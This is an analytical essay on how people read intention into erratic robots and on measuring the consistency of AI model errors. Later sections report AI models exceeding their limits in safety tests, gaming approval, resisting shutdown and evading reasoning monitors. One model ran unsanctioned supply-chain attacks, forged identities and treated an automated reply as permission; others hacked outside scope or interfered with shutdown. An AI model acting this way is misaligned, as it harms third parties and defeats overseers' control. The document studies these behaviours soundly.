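In another of their experiments, 55 visitors to a museum in Chicago typed ten yes-or-no questions to what they believed was the operating system of Asimo, a humanoid robot. Whatever they asked, the computer gave a fixed number of yeses and noes in random order. The visitors then rated the robot on five-point scales.

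| Answers | How predictable the robot seemed | How much of a mind it seemed to have |
|---|---|---|
| 5 yes, 5 no | 2.42 | 1.87 |
| 8 yes, 2 no | 2.88 | 1.57 |
| 2 yes, 8 no | 3.79 | 1.26 |

Visitors saw more of a mind in the robot the less predictable it seemed. However, the evenly divided answers differed clearly only from the answers that were mostly no, and the gap between the first two rows could be due to chance.

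In both of the last two rows, someone who knew the proportions could have guessed eight answers out of ten, yet visitors found the robot more predictable when it mostly answered no. Waytz and colleagues suggest that "no" may more often have been the right answer to what people asked. If so, visitors were judging whether each answer fitted its question, which the proportions of yes and no don't measure.

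Waytz and colleagues also changed people's impressions without changing the machine. They showed 63 people the same six videos of a household robot, stopping each one before the robot had finished what it was doing. Some people had to predict the ending and earned a dollar for each correct prediction. This group rated the robot's mind at 2.20 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.65 for people who merely watched. They also rated it slightly higher on qualities such as efficiency, so closer attention may have raised their ratings in general.

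In a final experiment, people were asked to describe a dog, a robot, an alarm clock or some moving shapes, either in human terms or objectively. Those who used human terms felt better able to understand and predict what they had described. Dennett recommends the intentional stance when it improves predictions, but Waytz and colleagues measured only how confident people felt. A packer who decides that Arm B is sulking may feel she understands it better and still be unable to guess which parcel it will drop next.

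### Wrong every time or wrong now and then

Few experiments have compared a conditional failure with an irregular one. *Do as I say* (Mubin and Bartneck, 2015) did so with Lego robots. People used spoken commands to steer a robot past four checkpoints and have it shoot balls at a target. They believed the robot understood speech, but an operator in another room listened and pressed the buttons.

One version of the robot always got a single command wrong, for example turning left whenever someone told it to turn right. Another version got three commands in every ten wrong. Mubin and Bartneck had randomly chosen beforehand which commands this version would get wrong, and they used the same list for everyone. The errors therefore looked random to the players but followed a set schedule.

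People rated the irregular robots as somewhat more humanlike, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. With only 23 people in the analysis, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The two groups of robots also made unequal numbers of errors, because the predictable group included a robot that made none and the unpredictable group included one that corrected its errors straight away. People may therefore have been responding to how often the robots went wrong instead of how regularly.

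The effect on behaviour was clearer. People left less time between commands when the robot was unpredictable, and they gave up sooner on a tedious task that was supposed to help calibrate its hearing. Mubin and Bartneck interpret both as a loss of patience. Some people whose robot always got the same command wrong stopped using that command. Packers could similarly deal with Arm C by taking the heavy parcels off the belt, but they have no such remedy for Arm B.

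### Dropping and throwing away

People distinguish between failing for lack of ability and failing for lack of effort. The psychologist Bernard Weiner found that observers think people control their effort but not their ability, and so place more blame on a student who failed after going to a party instead of studying than on one who failed after studying hard. In *When robots appear to have a mind*, Van der Woerdt and Haselager tested whether people make the same distinction with robots.

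In one experiment, 63 people watched videos of NAO, a small humanoid robot, failing at seven tasks. In one task, the robot had to put a toy giraffe in a box. Half of the viewers saw the giraffe slip from the robot's hands on the way. The others saw the robot grasp the giraffe properly and then throw it away. The giraffe missed the box in both videos, so a record of successes and failures would not distinguish them.

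Viewers rated the robot's agency (its control over the situation and its ability to make its own decisions) at 2.80 out of 5 when it seemed not to try and at 2.12 when it seemed unable. They also blamed it more when it seemed not to try (2.04 against 1.55) and were more disappointed in it, but they were no angrier and no more inclined to put it away or sell it. Viewers flatly denied that the robots had any human quality in about 26% of their answers about robots that seemed not to try and 44% of those about robots that seemed unable.

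Throwing a toy away is also more surprising than dropping it. When van der Woerdt and Haselager controlled for how predictable each viewer found the robot, the difference in agency shrank considerably but remained, while the differences in blame and disappointment disappeared. They accept that unpredictability may explain much of what they found. The viewers gave all their ratings in one sitting, so we can't tell whether surprise led them to see agency or seeing agency made the robot seem less predictable.

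Van der Woerdt and Haselager had staged both kinds of failure, so the robot was no more trying to get rid of the giraffe when it threw it than when it let it slip. Viewers were responding to how the robot moved. If Arm D switches off its suction when a parcel is badly gripped, the drop will look like a failure of ability, even though it helps meet the quota. If a technician gave Arm C's gripper a slight flick as it released a heavy parcel, Arm C would probably look like the one that wasn't trying.

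### Robots that cheat

A failure may look even more deliberate if the machine gains by it. *No Fair!!* (Short, Hart, Vu and Scassellati, 2010) describes a Yale experiment in which people played rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot. According to Hart's lecture slides, *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*, the robot played 20 fair rounds with people in the control condition. With a second group, it sometimes announced that it had won when it had lost. With a third, it sometimes changed its hand gesture after seeing that it had lost, so that it won.

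*Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) reports that people attributed more agency to the robots that cheated, and more to the one that changed its gesture than to the one that announced the wrong result. Short and colleagues concluded that cheating suggests a desire to win. People probably saw less agency in the wrong announcement because it could easily be explained by the robot misreading the player's hand. It is harder to think of a fault that would turn a losing gesture into a winning one at just the right moment.

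The word "cheat" already implies an intention, and these robots had none of their own. They changed gesture when the experimenters' procedure required it.

A 2015 experiment by Litoiu and colleagues, which Yasuda and colleagues also describe, varied what the robot gained. The robot changed its gesture in every condition, and the change produced one of four results:

- It turned a loss into a win.
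- It turned a win into a loss.
- It turned a win into a tie.
- It turned a loss into a tie.

People were more likely to see the robot as an agent when it cheated to win than in any of the other three conditions. The comparison resembles moving the counter in the warehouse, because in both cases the movement stays much the same while its consequences change. The result suggests that people give some weight to whom a deviation benefits, as well as to how odd it is.

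Litoiu and colleagues proposed that humans have evolved a "cheating detector" that protects them against exploitation. A simpler possibility is that people look for someone to blame when things go badly for them. Rock-paper-scissors can't separate these explanations, since whatever the robot gains the player loses. A game in which robot and player win or lose together would help, because the robot could then cheat to its own advantage without harming the player. The robot made less of an impression when it turned a loss into a tie than when it turned a loss into a win. This is awkward for both explanations, because a tie also helps the robot and deprives the player of a win.

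### Cheating, cursing and insulting

Yasuda and colleagues tested a third explanation, that cheating might suggest a mind simply because it breaks a social norm. When someone follows a norm, such as putting litter in a bin, the norm is enough to explain the behaviour. If they drop the litter in the street instead, people look for a reason in the person, such as laziness or indifference. If breaking a norm is what suggests a mind, other offences should have the same effect as cheating.

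Eighty people each played 30 rounds against a NAO robot. The robot did something unusual the first two times it lost between rounds 11 and 20. Depending on the group, it changed its gesture to win, swore, told the player "you still suck at this game", or said that it needed to stretch its hand and did so. It deviated in 2 of the 30 rounds in all four groups, so any difference between the groups had to come from the kind of deviation.

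The researchers counted the words that people spoke to the robot and calculated the share spoken in the two unusual rounds. Someone who talked equally in every round would have a share of 2/30, or 6.7%. The average share was 6.5% when the robot stretched its hand, 10.1% when it swore, 15.1% when it insulted the player and 35.5% when it cheated. The difference between cheating and insulting fell just short of statistical significance.

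People's faces showed strong reactions to all three offences. Swearing and insults mostly amused them, while cheating more often left them angry, confused or surprised. After the game, people were more likely to describe the robot as an agent with beliefs, intentions or desires if they had seen it cheat than if they had seen it stretch. But descriptions after cheating did not differ reliably from those after swearing or insults. The results are therefore compatible with the view that breaking any norm makes a robot seem to have a mind, and that cheating just has a stronger effect.

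People do not always judge a robot as they would a person who does the same thing. In *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*, Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014) showed 179 people videos of the board game Battleship. A player called Kevin, either a man or a robot, played honestly in one video and cheated in the other by moving a ship out of the line of fire. On a seven-point scale, cheating raised ratings of the man's intentionality from 5.02 to 5.81 and the robot's from 4.91 to 5.29, though the smaller rise for the robot could be due to chance. Cheating also made the robot seem more intelligent (from 4.95 to 5.22) but the man less intelligent (from 4.68 to 4.48). Ullman and colleagues suggest that people compared each player with what they would normally expect of a man or a robot, and cheating may be rather clever for a robot.

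People may also blame a robot for an ordinary mistake. Van der Woerdt and Haselager cite a 2012 experiment by Kahn and colleagues in which a robot misjudged people's performance in a game, which cost them a $20 prize. About 65% of them held the robot morally accountable to some degree.

### Two meanings of random

Abubshait and Wiese (2017), in *You Look Human, But Act Like a Machine*, assume that predictable behaviour suggests a mind more than random behaviour does, because earlier studies found that robots seemed more intentional when they behaved reliably or predictably. They showed 63 people an on-screen face that looked left or right. Half a second later a letter appeared on one side, and people had to identify it as quickly as possible. The letter appeared on the side where the face was looking in 80% of trials for one group and 50% for the other. Each person saw two faces, one a blend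 of 80% human and 20% robot, and the other 20% human and 80% robot.

People followed the reliable gaze more. With the reliable gaze, they were on average 26.4 milliseconds faster when the letter appeared where the face was looking than on the other side. With the random gaze, the difference was 15.4 milliseconds. Reliability did not affect whether they thought the face had a mind, but the face's appearance did. After the task, the more human face averaged 5.29 on an eight-point scale and the more robotic one 3.63.

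The stronger response to reliable gaze doesn't require any belief about minds. Suppose that looking where the face looks saves an amount of time g when the letter is there and costs the same amount when it isn't. With the reliable face, a person who follows its gaze saves on average

0.8g − 0.2g = 0.6g

and with the random face she saves 0.5g − 0.5g = 0. Following a printed arrow that was right 80% of the time would pay just as well.

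So this experiment does not show that reliability suggests a mind, and it conflicts less with Ebert and Wegner's than the wording suggests. The two pairs of researchers mean different things by "random". Ebert and Wegner's random alien performed its actions in an irregular order. Abubshait and Wiese showed both groups faces that looked left and right in an irregular order, and varied whether the gaze direction gave any information about where the letter would appear.

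The studies also asked different questions. Ebert and Wegner asked mainly about free choice. Abubshait and Wiese asked whether the face had a mind, and they suspect that people judged this by how much it looked like something with a mind, in which case its behaviour would have had little effect on their answers. Ebert and Wegner's alien was a plain triangle, so viewers had little except its movements to judge by.

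Arm D's drops follow bad grips, so they are irregular in Ebert and Wegner's sense but reliable in Abubshait and Wiese's. A packer who sees only the intervals between drops might think the arm capricious, while one who has noticed the grips might think it is calculating or has a weak pump.

### On the screen and in the room

Many of these impressions come from people who only read about gadgets, watched triangles, or saw videos of robots. *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to be careful with such results. Earlier studies, including one by Wykowska and colleagues in 2014, had found that people see more of a mind in an on-screen character if they believe a human controls it. Wallkötter and colleagues wanted to know whether what people are told about a robot, and how sociably it behaves, have similar effects.

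In online experiments, both a robot's description and its behavior seemed to affect how much mind people attributed to it. People who read a description that suggested a mind rated a NAO robot's mental capacities at 2.79 on a five-point scale, while those who read a more mechanical description of the same facts rated them at 2.14. In a separate video experiment, a robot that waved, nodded and looked at its partner scored 2.39, and a less sociable version scored 1.79.

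The researchers then had 99 people play a puzzle called the Tower of Hanoi with a real robot in sessions of about 25 minutes. The description and the sociable behaviour each made a difference of only 0.19, and neither was statistically significant. Wallkötter and colleagues tentatively suggest that any single cue matters less in a real encounter because people have many other cues to use. They are cautious because the participants, place and session length also differed from the online experiment. When they compared the online and real results directly, they could not rule out that the effects were the same size.

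Their robots made no deliberate errors, so the study does not test whether an erratic machine seems to have a mind. It does raise the question of whether Ebert and Wegner's result, or the one with the gadgets, would hold for people who had spent a morning beside a real parcel arm. The cheating experiments are less open to this doubt, since the players in New Haven sat opposite a robot and still reacted strongly.

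### Impressions as evidence

The ratings can change even when the machine chooses its actions the same way. Wallkötter and colleagues' robot searched the puzzle's possible moves for the shortest solution, which makes it an agent by the minimal definition. Its sociable and unsociable versions used the same search, yet the sociable one scored 0.60 higher on video. Waytz and colleagues showed viewers a household robot that behaved exactly the same whether or not the viewers stood to win a dollar.

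Engineers might still hope to use a packer's impression as evidence about an arm. The likelihood ratio would be the probability that she would think a drop deliberate if it served one of the arm's goals, divided by the probability that she would think so if it did not. The experiments help estimate only the second probability, because the researchers arranged every thrown giraffe and changed gesture, so none of these failures served a goal that the robot itself was pursuing. To estimate the first, someone would have to show people failures by a machine like Arm D, mixed with similar-looking failures by a machine like Arm B.

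Suppose such an experiment found that 60% of packers thought Arm D's drops were deliberate and 50% thought the same of Arm B's. One packer's opinion that the drops were deliberate would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which is very weak evidence. The engineers couldn't fix this by asking a hundred packers and multiplying the ratios together, because the packers' errors may be related. If the gripper opens with a flick, all hundred will see it, and many will be misled in the same way.

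These impressions might count for more on Turing's observer-dependent view of intelligence, but only until someone explains the behaviour, and the explanation here is short. In two of the experiments, the players were right to sense a person behind the robot, because an operator outside the room controlled Yasuda and colleagues' NAO and another controlled Mubin and Bartneck's Lego robots. Both sets of experimenters, however, had decided beforehand which deviations would occur.

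A packer's suspicion can still be useful if she can say what prompted it. The engineers learn about her rather than the arm if she says it has a will of its own, but if she says it only lets go of parcels it has gripped badly, they can check the log for that pattern and then move the counter.

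## Experiments on the errors of AI models

Engineers cannot give Arm B the same parcel thirty times under identical conditions, because each lift slightly wears the suction cup and may dent the parcel. Researchers can come much closer to identical conditions with a language model, a program that produces text and, in many products, also runs commands on a computer. They can start it on the same question repeatedly and see whether it makes the same mistake each time.

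### Why repeated runs differ

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step, the network computes a score z for every token it knows, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, a number that the developer or user chooses. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

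Suppose there are only two possible tokens, "hold" with a score of 2 and "drop" with a score of 0. The software picks "drop" about 12% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 3.4% of the time at 0.6. As the temperature approaches zero, so does the chance of picking "drop".

These small chances add up over a long text. If the model makes a hundred such choices at a temperature of 0.6, it will pick the more probable token every time in only about 3% of runs. Each token also becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next scores, so one unusual token can change the rest of the answer.

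Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, sampled from Alibaba's Qwen3 models at a temperature of 0.6. They limited each draw to the 20 most probable tokens and excluded the least probable tokens that together made up the last 5% of the probability. Each run had its own seed, so the draws were pseudorandom.

This variation between runs is planned noise, since developers add it on purpose and set its strength, but they don't set the rate of wrong answers. A warehouse that programs Arm B to drop one parcel in a hundred chooses that rate, whereas nobody decides that a language model will give a particular wrong answer in one run out of ten. How often the model gives that answer depends on the network's scores, which come from its training. Planned noise therefore explains why runs differ, but not why one mistake is common and another never happens.

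### Bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues wanted to know whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess", whose actions do not further any goal. They used a formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Statisticians usually calculate these quantities for a model retrained several times, but Hägele and colleagues calculated them for repeated runs of a single trained model. They defined error-incoherence as the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if all the error comes from scatter around a correct average.

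Two hypothetical models each answer the same multiple-choice question 30 times. The question has four options, A to D, and A is correct. Both models are wrong 18 times, but Model 1 answers B every time it is wrong, while Model 2 answers B, C and D six times each.

Four numbers represent each answer, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. The correct answer, A, is (1, 0, 0, 0). The error of an answer is the sum of its squared differences from the correct answer, which is 0 for A and 2 for any other option. Both models answer incorrectly 60% of the time, so their average error is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

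Model 1's average answer is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0), so its squared bias is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. Model 2's average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), so its squared bias is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48. The rest of each model's error is variance.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in 30 runs | 12 A, 18 B | 12 A, 6 B, 6 C, 6 D |
| Average error | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Squared bias | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Variance | 0.48 | 0.72 |
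| Error-incoherence | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The measure separates two models with the same deviation rate, which the rate alone cannot do. It does not measure randomness as such, however. A model that chose among the four options by rolling a fair die would have a squared bias of 0.75 and a variance of 0.75, and would score only 0.5. (Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version based on logarithms, but found the same general pattern with the version shown here.)

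If a task has only two possible outcomes, such as dropping a parcel or carrying it, and the probability of failure is p, then the squared bias is p², the variance is p(1 − p) and the error is p. Error-incoherence is therefore 1 − p, so for a single task it contains no information beyond the deviation rate.

If engineers could replay the same parcel many times, Arm B would score 0.99. Arm A would also score 0.99 if its counter kept running between replays, although it is not random. Arm C would score 0 on a heavy parcel, and Arm D would score 0 on a badly gripped one when dropping it helped. A low score would therefore distinguish Arms C and D from Arm B, but it would not distinguish Arm C's weak pump from Arm D's quota. Researchers have trained language models to change their behaviour when the prompt contains a certain date, but the researchers chose the schedule themselves.

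### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, from the AI company Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini, from OpenAI, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. All of these can produce a stretch of written reasoning before they answer. The main tasks were:

- multiple-choice questions on science (a test called GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU)
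- repairs to real software, which automatic tests then checked (SWE-bench)
- questions about the model's own attitudes, for example whether it would accept changes to its training objectives

The researchers normally collected at least 30 samples for each question. On one question about disconnection, chosen because the answers varied so much, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options in almost every sample.

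The 30 samples for a GPQA or MMLU question consisted of three runs with each of ten different sets of example questions placed before the real one. If a model always answered incorrectly with three of the sets and never with the other seven, that would be a conditional failure, like Arm C's, but the measure would count most of the error as variance.

In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

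That comparison still relies on naturally occurring differences. Changing the reasoning budget, a setting the companies offer that allows a model more reasoning, is closer to an intervention. When Hägele and colleagues raised this budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning made errors less consistent, raising the budget should have increased error-incoherence. Perhaps a model sometimes has difficulty during a run, which causes both the extra reasoning and the erratic answer. The companies do not publish how their budgets work, so the setting may change more than the length of the reasoning.

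The effect of model size on the consistency of errors varied with question difficulty and model family. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were less consistent or about as consistent, a trend that Hägele and colleagues describe as noisy. The results for Gemma 3 were broadly similar, but Llama 3's errors did not become less consistent with size on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

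They also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. The variance came from differences in where the paths ended after 4,096 different starts, not from sampling, because the temperature was zero.

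The remaining evidence on intelligence came from a survey that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's researchers, published in 2023. One group of people ranked 60 humans, animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single set of goals explained their behaviour. Those ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. Only 15 people took part, and four of them just supplied the names to be ranked. The rankings are also impressions, similar to those people form of erratic robots.

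Averaging several answers makes errors more consistent because it divides the variance by the number of answers averaged and leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging six of Model 2's answers at a time would reduce its variance from 0.72 to 0.12 and its error-incoherence from 0.6 to 0.2. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the pattern for averages of up to 32 answers, using 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question. Averaging is of little use for actions that nobody can undo, such as dropping a parcel.

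Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI systems doing complex tasks will probably fail in inconsistent ways, more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a stable goal. They made an exception for badly chosen training goals, which a system might pursue consistently. They ran the experiments in the summer of 2025, and newer models have since replaced all the ones they tested, so the figures may not hold for the newer models.

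### The critics and a reply

Critics disputed the measure's name as much as the results. The researchers originally called it "incoherence", but a broken model that answers B to every question scores 0, meaning perfectly coherent, even though it pursues no goal. One of the researchers accepted that the word suggested too much, and that consistency of errors across samples would have been a more exact description.

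A high error-incoherence score can be just as misleading. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of 0.999999999, because its squared bias is negligible next to its variance. The critics saw no reason to infer from such a score that the model would not pursue a harmful goal. A poker player who bluffs with a calculated share of her losing hands would also score high, because the measure counts deliberate variation as incoherence.

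Other critics thought the experiments were compatible with more than one conclusion. Short reasoning may plausibly support only one or two of the options, while long reasoning can support any of them. Answers would then be more scattered after longer reasoning because of the questions, whichever model answered them. Comparing long and short runs on the same question does not rule this out.

The main finding, that error-incoherence rises on harder tasks, was not mathematically guaranteed, although one critic considered it obvious because anyone makes more careless mistakes on a harder task. If a model's failure rate on a pass-or-fail test rises from 20% to 60%, its error-incoherence falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The score rises on harder tasks only if the failures are spread over many tests that the model sometimes passes, instead of being concentrated in a few that it always fails.

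Another objection was that the small networks were biased because they lacked ability. The lower bias in larger networks is therefore not evidence about whether a capable system would want something its makers did not.

Sohl-Dickstein agreed that the broken model counts as coherent. He defended the measure as a way to study what a capable model's remaining failures look like, since AI companies work to reduce the total error and give little attention to how it divides into bias and variance. In his view, a model with high variance and very little bias would be much less worrying, because any unwanted goal it pursued would change from one run to the next. He also thought that measured trends in current models were a better guide to future ones than thought experiments. He called parts of the blog post that accompanied the paper sloppy, apologised for them and revised the post.

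He also responded to the criticism that the paper ignored models that secretly pursue a goal of their own. He argued that such a model would keep producing the same unwanted result, so its failures would appear as bias.

This is true of a model that acts on its secret goal nearly every time. A model that acted on its secret goal in only one run out of ten, and made no other mistakes, would score 0.9 on a yes-or-no outcome, the same as a model with no secret goal and a one-in-ten chance of a slip. A model with a secret goal that behaved well whenever it recognised a test would make no errors for researchers to divide up.

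The measure also requires a right answer, so it works best for questions that researchers already know how to mark. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot apply it with confidence to hidden goals.

### Attacks that nobody requested

Tests of models acting on their own often record only whether a run contained something forbidden. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published such a test, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, on 28 September 2026. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims by tampering with software they rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the share of runs in which each of three OpenAI models completed such an attack outside the scope of its task.

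| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | None |

Everything took place in a simulation, so no attack reached a live system. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block Astra from such activity. Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

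If every run had set the same task, the yes-or-no formula would give Astra an error-incoherence of 0.71 and Sol 0.94. Yet the steps within an attack worked towards the same goal. Astra created false identities, used them to deceive developers, and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, all of which made the attack more likely to succeed. A model can therefore be inconsistent between runs but well organised within one, and error-incoherence measures only the inconsistency between runs.

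The difference between Astra's 29.2% and Sol's 6.3% does not by itself show that Astra was more inclined to attack, because a completed attack requires both an attempt and the ability to carry it out. For example, if both models made an attempt in 30% of runs, but Astra succeeded in 97% of its attempts and Sol in 21%, their rates of completed attacks would be about 29% and 6.3%.

The models differed greatly in ability. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI later had both try to break into a well-defended simulated company. Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. Ability is probably not the whole explanation, since AISI also found that Astra had a higher overall rate of unsanctioned attack activities, and creating a fake account does not require the same skill as completing an attack.

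Other tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall in its own evaluations. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a simulation that produced 34 serious warnings about Astra in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 about Sol. However, Astra caused more warnings than Sol for one behaviour, searching for login credentials.

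These results need not contradict each other. Arm C's deviation rate depends on how many heavy parcels come down the belt, and a model's rate similarly depends on which situations the testers choose. A simulation of thousands of varied tasks may contain few in which an attack would help. Since neither 29.2% nor six in 10,000 is a fixed property of Astra, neither measures how strongly it intends to attack.

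The coherence of the attacks is better evidence of agency than their rate. By the minimal definition, a model that invents an identity and uses it to get closer to a target is acting in pursuit of a goal. It is unclear whether the goal is the model's own, because testers give these models a task and an attack outside the permitted area may be a way to complete it, much as Arm D's drops are a way to meet a quota that the engineers chose.

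What the model takes to be real also matters. According to AISI, the main limitation of its results is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. A model that thinks its targets are imaginary may attack them without being disposed to attack real ones, while a model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than usual.

Researchers often look for the answer in the model's written reasoning, which is how AISI learned that Astra had noticed the automated reply. That reasoning is useful but not conclusive, because OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade the systems that monitor it, mostly in tests that instructed them to do so. OpenAI saw no evidence that the models hid one line of reasoning inside another.

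### Unclear instructions

Some unwanted actions may happen simply because nobody made clear what the model was allowed to do. In July 2026, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks, with a connection to the real internet, and found unsanctioned actions in ten runs (8.2%). Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and Sol took the other two, so the overall rate includes five models that took none.

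According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. They did not cover how the agents could use the internet, which AISI had provided for downloading tools. AISI identified this omission as a possible contributing cause. Sol's two actions were part of its attempt to get into the simulated network and retrieve the item it had to find, so they served the task AISI had set.

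Even a clear record of an agent's actions leaves some doubt about its intentions. AISI was unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real. Anthropic describes a clearer example from other tests, in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

For the later simulations with Astra, AISI changed the wording of the instructions, which now limited the model to a list of local targets and ruled out everything else. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target, so unclear wording cannot explain all of the attacks. The model may have given more weight to its task than to the limit, or an instruction from the start of a long run may have lost its influence by the time the model acted. Rewriting the instructions again would do little to separate these explanations.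 Repeating the limit just before each risky step would do more, because it would help a model that had lost track of the limit and make less difference to one that had put the task first.

In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gave language models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that their computer would soon shut down. Some models, including OpenAI's o3, interfered with the shutdown program and kept working on the problems. Observers disagreed about whether the models were trying to preserve themselves.

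Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, two researchers at Google DeepMind, proposed that the models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and could not tell which instruction took priority. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped interfering with it. This is strong evidence that the original behaviour did not come from a fixed drive to keep running, since such a drive should have persisted under the clearer prompt.

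Palisade then repeated its experiment with more models and several wordings. Clearer instructions reduced the interference in many cases, but some models still interfered, and they did so more often when told in the prompt that they would never run again after the shutdown. That result fits self-preservation better than confusion about priorities. It could also occur if that wording led the models to draw on the many stories in their training text about machines that refuse to be switched off.

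In all these versions, the model still had problems to solve, so staying on served both the task and the model's survival. An experimenter could separate the two by announcing the shutdown after the last problem. A model that interfered only to finish the task should then allow the shutdown, while one that was preserving itself should interfere as often as before.

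## Failures of machines in use

Investigators usually examine a machine after it has failed, so they cannot set the conditions in advance as Palisade did. But they can often read its code, question the people who wrote it and find out who earned money from the repairs.

### Counters that ran out

In November 2019, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) warned customers that some of its solid-state drives would fail after 32,768 hours of operation. The bulletin, which appears in StorageNewsletter's *HPE Firmware to Fix SSD Failure* (2019), told them to update the firmware, the software built into a drive, before then. According to StorageReview's *HPE Announces Critical Firmware Update for Specific SAS SSDs*, the limit is 3 years, 270 days and 8 hours, and customers who did not update in time would lose both the drive and its data. HPE expected drives that entered service together to fail together,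 so a backup drive from the same delivery might not help.

The drive may have failed because of how its firmware counted hours, since 32,768 is 2¹⁵. Computers often store a whole number in 16 binary digits, one of which records whether the number is negative. The largest number that fits is 32,767, and adding 1 to it typically gives −32,768. If the firmware counted hours this way, the drive's recorded age would have become negative at 32,768 hours. An hour picked at random between 20,000 and 60,000 would have had about a 1 in 40,000 chance of being 32,768.

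The drives' manufacturer reported the fault to HPE, which then published the hour of failure and the remedy. People profiting from a hidden timer would not disclose it, so this is evidence against sabotage, even though a saboteur could have chosen 32,768 hours to make a timer look like a programming mistake.

In March 2020, HPE announced a second fault, which made drives fail at 40,000 hours. The bulletin, in StorageNewsletter's *Some SAS SSDs From HPE and Other Companies* (2020), describes the failure as similar to the first but unrelated. The number 40,000 is round in decimal and is not a power of two, which suggests that a person typed it somewhere. That would not show that the person wanted drives to fail. An engineer might have typed it as the size of a table, for example, without considering what would happen when the table was full.

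The Boeing 787 had a fault of the same kind that could have had much worse consequences. In April 2015, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered operators to switch off the electrical power on every 787 at least once every 120 days. The units controlling the generators contain a software counter that overflows after 248 days of continuous power, which puts the unit into a failsafe mode (Federal Register, 2015). If the four main units had started up at the same time, all four would do this at once, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating current, even in flight. Laboratory testing had revealed the problem.

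The directive does not give the counter's unit, but 248 days is what one would expect from a counter of hundredths of a second that uses 32 binary digits, including one for the sign. Such a counter overflows at 2³¹:

2³¹ = 2,147,483,648 hundredths of a second

2,147,483,648 / 100 = 21,474,836.48 seconds

21,474,836.48 / 86,400 = 248.55 days

Other common designs would have failed at quite different times.

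| Unit counted | Overflow at 2³¹ | Overflow at 2³² (no sign digit) |
|---|---|---|
| Thousandths of a second | 24.9 days | 49.7 days |
| Hundredths of a second | 248.6 days | 497.1 days |
| Tenths of a second | 2,485.5 days | 4,971.0 days |

The FAA's temporary remedy worked because switching the power off resets the count. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) later required a permanent remedy, new software in all six of an aircraft's generator control units.

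Restarting a machine can also show whether a failure depends on running time or on the date. Two 787s that powered up a week apart would have reached the limit a week apart, and a restart would have postponed the failure by as long as the aircraft had already been running. If the timer had depended on the calendar, both aircraft would have failed on the same day however often anyone restarted them. Neither result would distinguish an accident from sabotage, because a saboteur can use either kind of timer.

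### Spreadsheets that failed after set dates

David Tinley's logic bombs at Siemens depended on dates. The programs were spreadsheets that Siemens used to manage orders, according to a Law360 report cited by SecurityWeek. Signorini (2019), in *Harrison City man sentenced to federal prison, probation in logic bomb case*, reports that they caused trouble about every three months. That interval is not very suspicious in itself, since much office work follows a quarterly cycle and a spreadsheet might break without sabotage whenever a new quarter begins.

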